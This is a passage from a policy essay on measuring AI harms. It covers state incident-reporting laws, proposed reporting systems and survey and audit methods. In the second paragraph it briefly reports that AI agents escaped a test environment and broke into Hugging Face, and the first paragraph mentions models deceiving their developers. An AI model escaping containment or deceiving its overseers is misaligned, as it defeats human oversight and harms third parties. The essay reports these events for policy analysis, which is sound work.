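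The American laws cover a much narrower set of events. Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that all three states define a critical safety incident using the same four categories. Three of the categories require actual harm: death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model, death or injury after a developer loses control of one, and a catastrophe. A catastrophe means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A deepfake scam, an unfair refusal of credit or a suicide after months of talking to a chatbot would normally fit none of these categories.

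The laws may not cover even a serious security breach. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody was physically hurt, so only the category for deception could apply. Arnold and Llerena argue that the agents may not have deceived OpenAI in the legal sense, and that it would be hard to show that the breach had materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. OpenAI disclosed the breach voluntarily, but a less open company might have concluded that it had no duty to do so.

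The reports contain little information. According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, New York's form covers the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the company was using the model internally. Members of the public can also submit reports. In New York, developers must report within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation.

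The public will not see the individual reports. From January 2028, New York's oversight office must produce a report using anonymised and combined information, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A similar arrangement starts in California in 2027. Arnold and Llerena warn that restrictions on sharing could keep companies' assessments of their internal AI use within an Illinois state agency.

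None of these laws will yield a harm rate, because none requires companies to report exposure as well as incidents. The counts will probably also be too small to show a trend. If a state received six reports over two years and the underlying risk stayed constant, there would be about a one in three chance that at least four came in the second year, which would make the risk appear to have at least doubled.

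### Making companies look, and tell

A company that doesn't search for incidents will have fewer to report. Arnold and Llerena point out that if a duty to report depends on a company's own risk assessment, and the law sets no minimum standard for it, the company has a reason to do the assessment badly or not at all. They suggest minimum requirements, regular reports instead of a rush before each product launch, and letting companies combine and anonymise their findings. For measuring trends, companies should also have to state how many records they searched and how.

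Companies also exploit loose definitions. Wei and Heim cite a study of state data breach laws, some of which didn't require companies to report the theft of encrypted data. Companies used this exemption even when the thief had also taken the key. In states that closed the loophole, consumers' complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. The same study found that requiring companies to report breaches to state attorneys general reduced complaints of identity theft by about 10%, perhaps because companies became more careful. A good reporting law could therefore increase reports while reducing harm.

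Researchers and legislators have proposed several broader systems:

| Proposal | Who would report | Main idea |
|---|---|---|
| Wei and Heim | Companies, employees, users and others, through several channels | Separate systems for learning from mistakes and for holding companies responsible |
| CSET | Companies by law; individuals, journalists and watchdogs by choice | One national standard and an independent agency to investigate |
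| Bills involving NIST | Anyone covered by a voluntary scheme | A reporting system at the US standards agency |
| Citizens and Technology Lab | Companies throughout the supply chain | Risk criteria based on what an AI system can do and where people use it |

Wei and Heim set out design choices rather than a single plan. They argue that people are less willing to report mistakes to an agency that can punish them. US aviation avoids this problem by having NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, collect voluntary safety reports. NASA has received more than two million since 1975. But when the railways copied the scheme, only 23 of about 800 companies joined. AI companies compete fiercely and guard technical details, so they may respond more like the railways than like aviation.

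CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, recommends combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting, and collecting a standard set of information on each case. It found that voluntary reporting in healthcare had missed incidents and produced data analysts could not compare. The bills that Wei and Heim list would have NIST run a voluntary scheme, which would have the same problems unless it used common definitions.

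*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026), a proposal from Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, objects to laws that apply only to models trained with huge amounts of computing power. It argues that a smaller model can be more dangerous if it controls a computer, and cites a demonstration in which openly available models powered a computer worm that adapted as it spread. It calls for reports from companies that deploy AI as well as those that develop it, cheaper ways to report, and disclosure of conflicts of interest.

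Their approach would cover the most harm, and CSET's would make the reports most comparable. For measuring trends, common definitions should come first, because adding new groups of reporters raises the count even when harm hasn't changed. All four proposals would still need exposure figures from another source.

Regulators would learn more by requiring chatbot companies to count and classify their users' complaints than by opening another public reporting website, because consumers tend to complain to the company. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who had reported a problem with a product told the retailer or service provider, while 10% told a government agency.

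### Measuring the reporting fraction again

The survey, the sentinel sites and the audits each produce a list of known cases. Researchers can check how many of those cases also reached the reporting system, as Raval did with the customers of fraudulent companies.

Suppose the sentinel hospitals confirm 200 cases and 12 of them appear in a regulator's records, a reporting fraction of 6%. Two years later, 24 of another 200 confirmed cases appear, so the fraction is now 12%. If the regulator's total has also doubled, the best estimate is that the amount of harm hasn't changed.

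With only 200 cases, though, the first fraction could plausibly be from 3.5% to 10%, so each report could represent between 10 and 29 real cases. Researchers would need several hundred more cases to correct a reported total with any confidence. They should also repeat the study whenever a reporting form changes or a scandal draws attention to a harm, and estimate the fraction separately for deaths and lesser injuries.

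The check works only if taking part in the study doesn't affect reporting. A doctor who has just confirmed that a chatbot encouraged self-harm may feel obliged to tell the regulator, which would make the system look more complete than it is elsewhere. Researchers can reduce this bias by matching cases and reports from before the study, although they would need legal permission to link patients' records.

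### Choosing an instrument for each harm

The best instrument depends on how common a harm is and on who can see it.

| Kind of harm | Example | Main instrument | Useful check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common and noticeable | Losing money to an AI-assisted scam | Repeated survey | Bank records |
| Rare and severe | Self-harm that a chatbot encouraged | Sentinel hospitals | Mandatory reports of deaths |
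| Hidden from the victim | Unfair refusal of credit | Outside audit of decisions | Test applications |
| Hidden by the victim | Sexual deepfakes | Private, self-completed survey | School and police records |
| Diffuse | Emotional dependence on a chatbot | Repeated interviews with the same users | Company records of use |

When victims can't see the harm, auditors have to start from the decisions. For credit, they could send lenders pairs of test applications that differ only in the applicant's postcode. For facial recognition, they could draw 1,000 police searches at random, find out which led to an arrest, and check whether the police had the right person. That would give the number of wrongful arrests per search, which can't be calculated from news reports or a count of police forces with the technology. But if only one search in 10,000 led to a wrongful arrest, auditors would need a much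 larger sample or would have to start from the arrests.

Diffuse harms, such as dependence on chatbots, have no single event to count. Researchers could ask the same people every six months how much they rely on a chatbot, whether they have tried to cut down, and whether they see less of their friends. That would show whether dependence was becoming more common, but people may turn to chatbots because they are already lonely. To separate cause from effect, a company could recruit users who agree to take part, offer a random half of them a tool for limiting their use, and let outsiders compare the two groups.

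All these definitions will need to change as AI does. A questionnaire from 2022 would not have asked about AI agents, and a fixed list of harms would show a false decline if new harms replaced the old ones. When the US government redesigned its crime survey in the early 1990s, it ran the old and new versions side by side. The new version recorded considerably more violent crime, which would have looked like a real increase without the overlap.

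An AI survey could do the same. Suppose the old questions give a harm rate of 1.5% and the new ones, asked of a similar group at the same time, give 1.8%, which is 1.2 times as high. If the new questions give 2.1% the following year, dividing by 1.2 gives a comparable figure of about 1.75% under the old definition, so harm has risen by about a sixth. Researchers should also keep the original description of each case, because later analysts may need to sort the cases into new categories.
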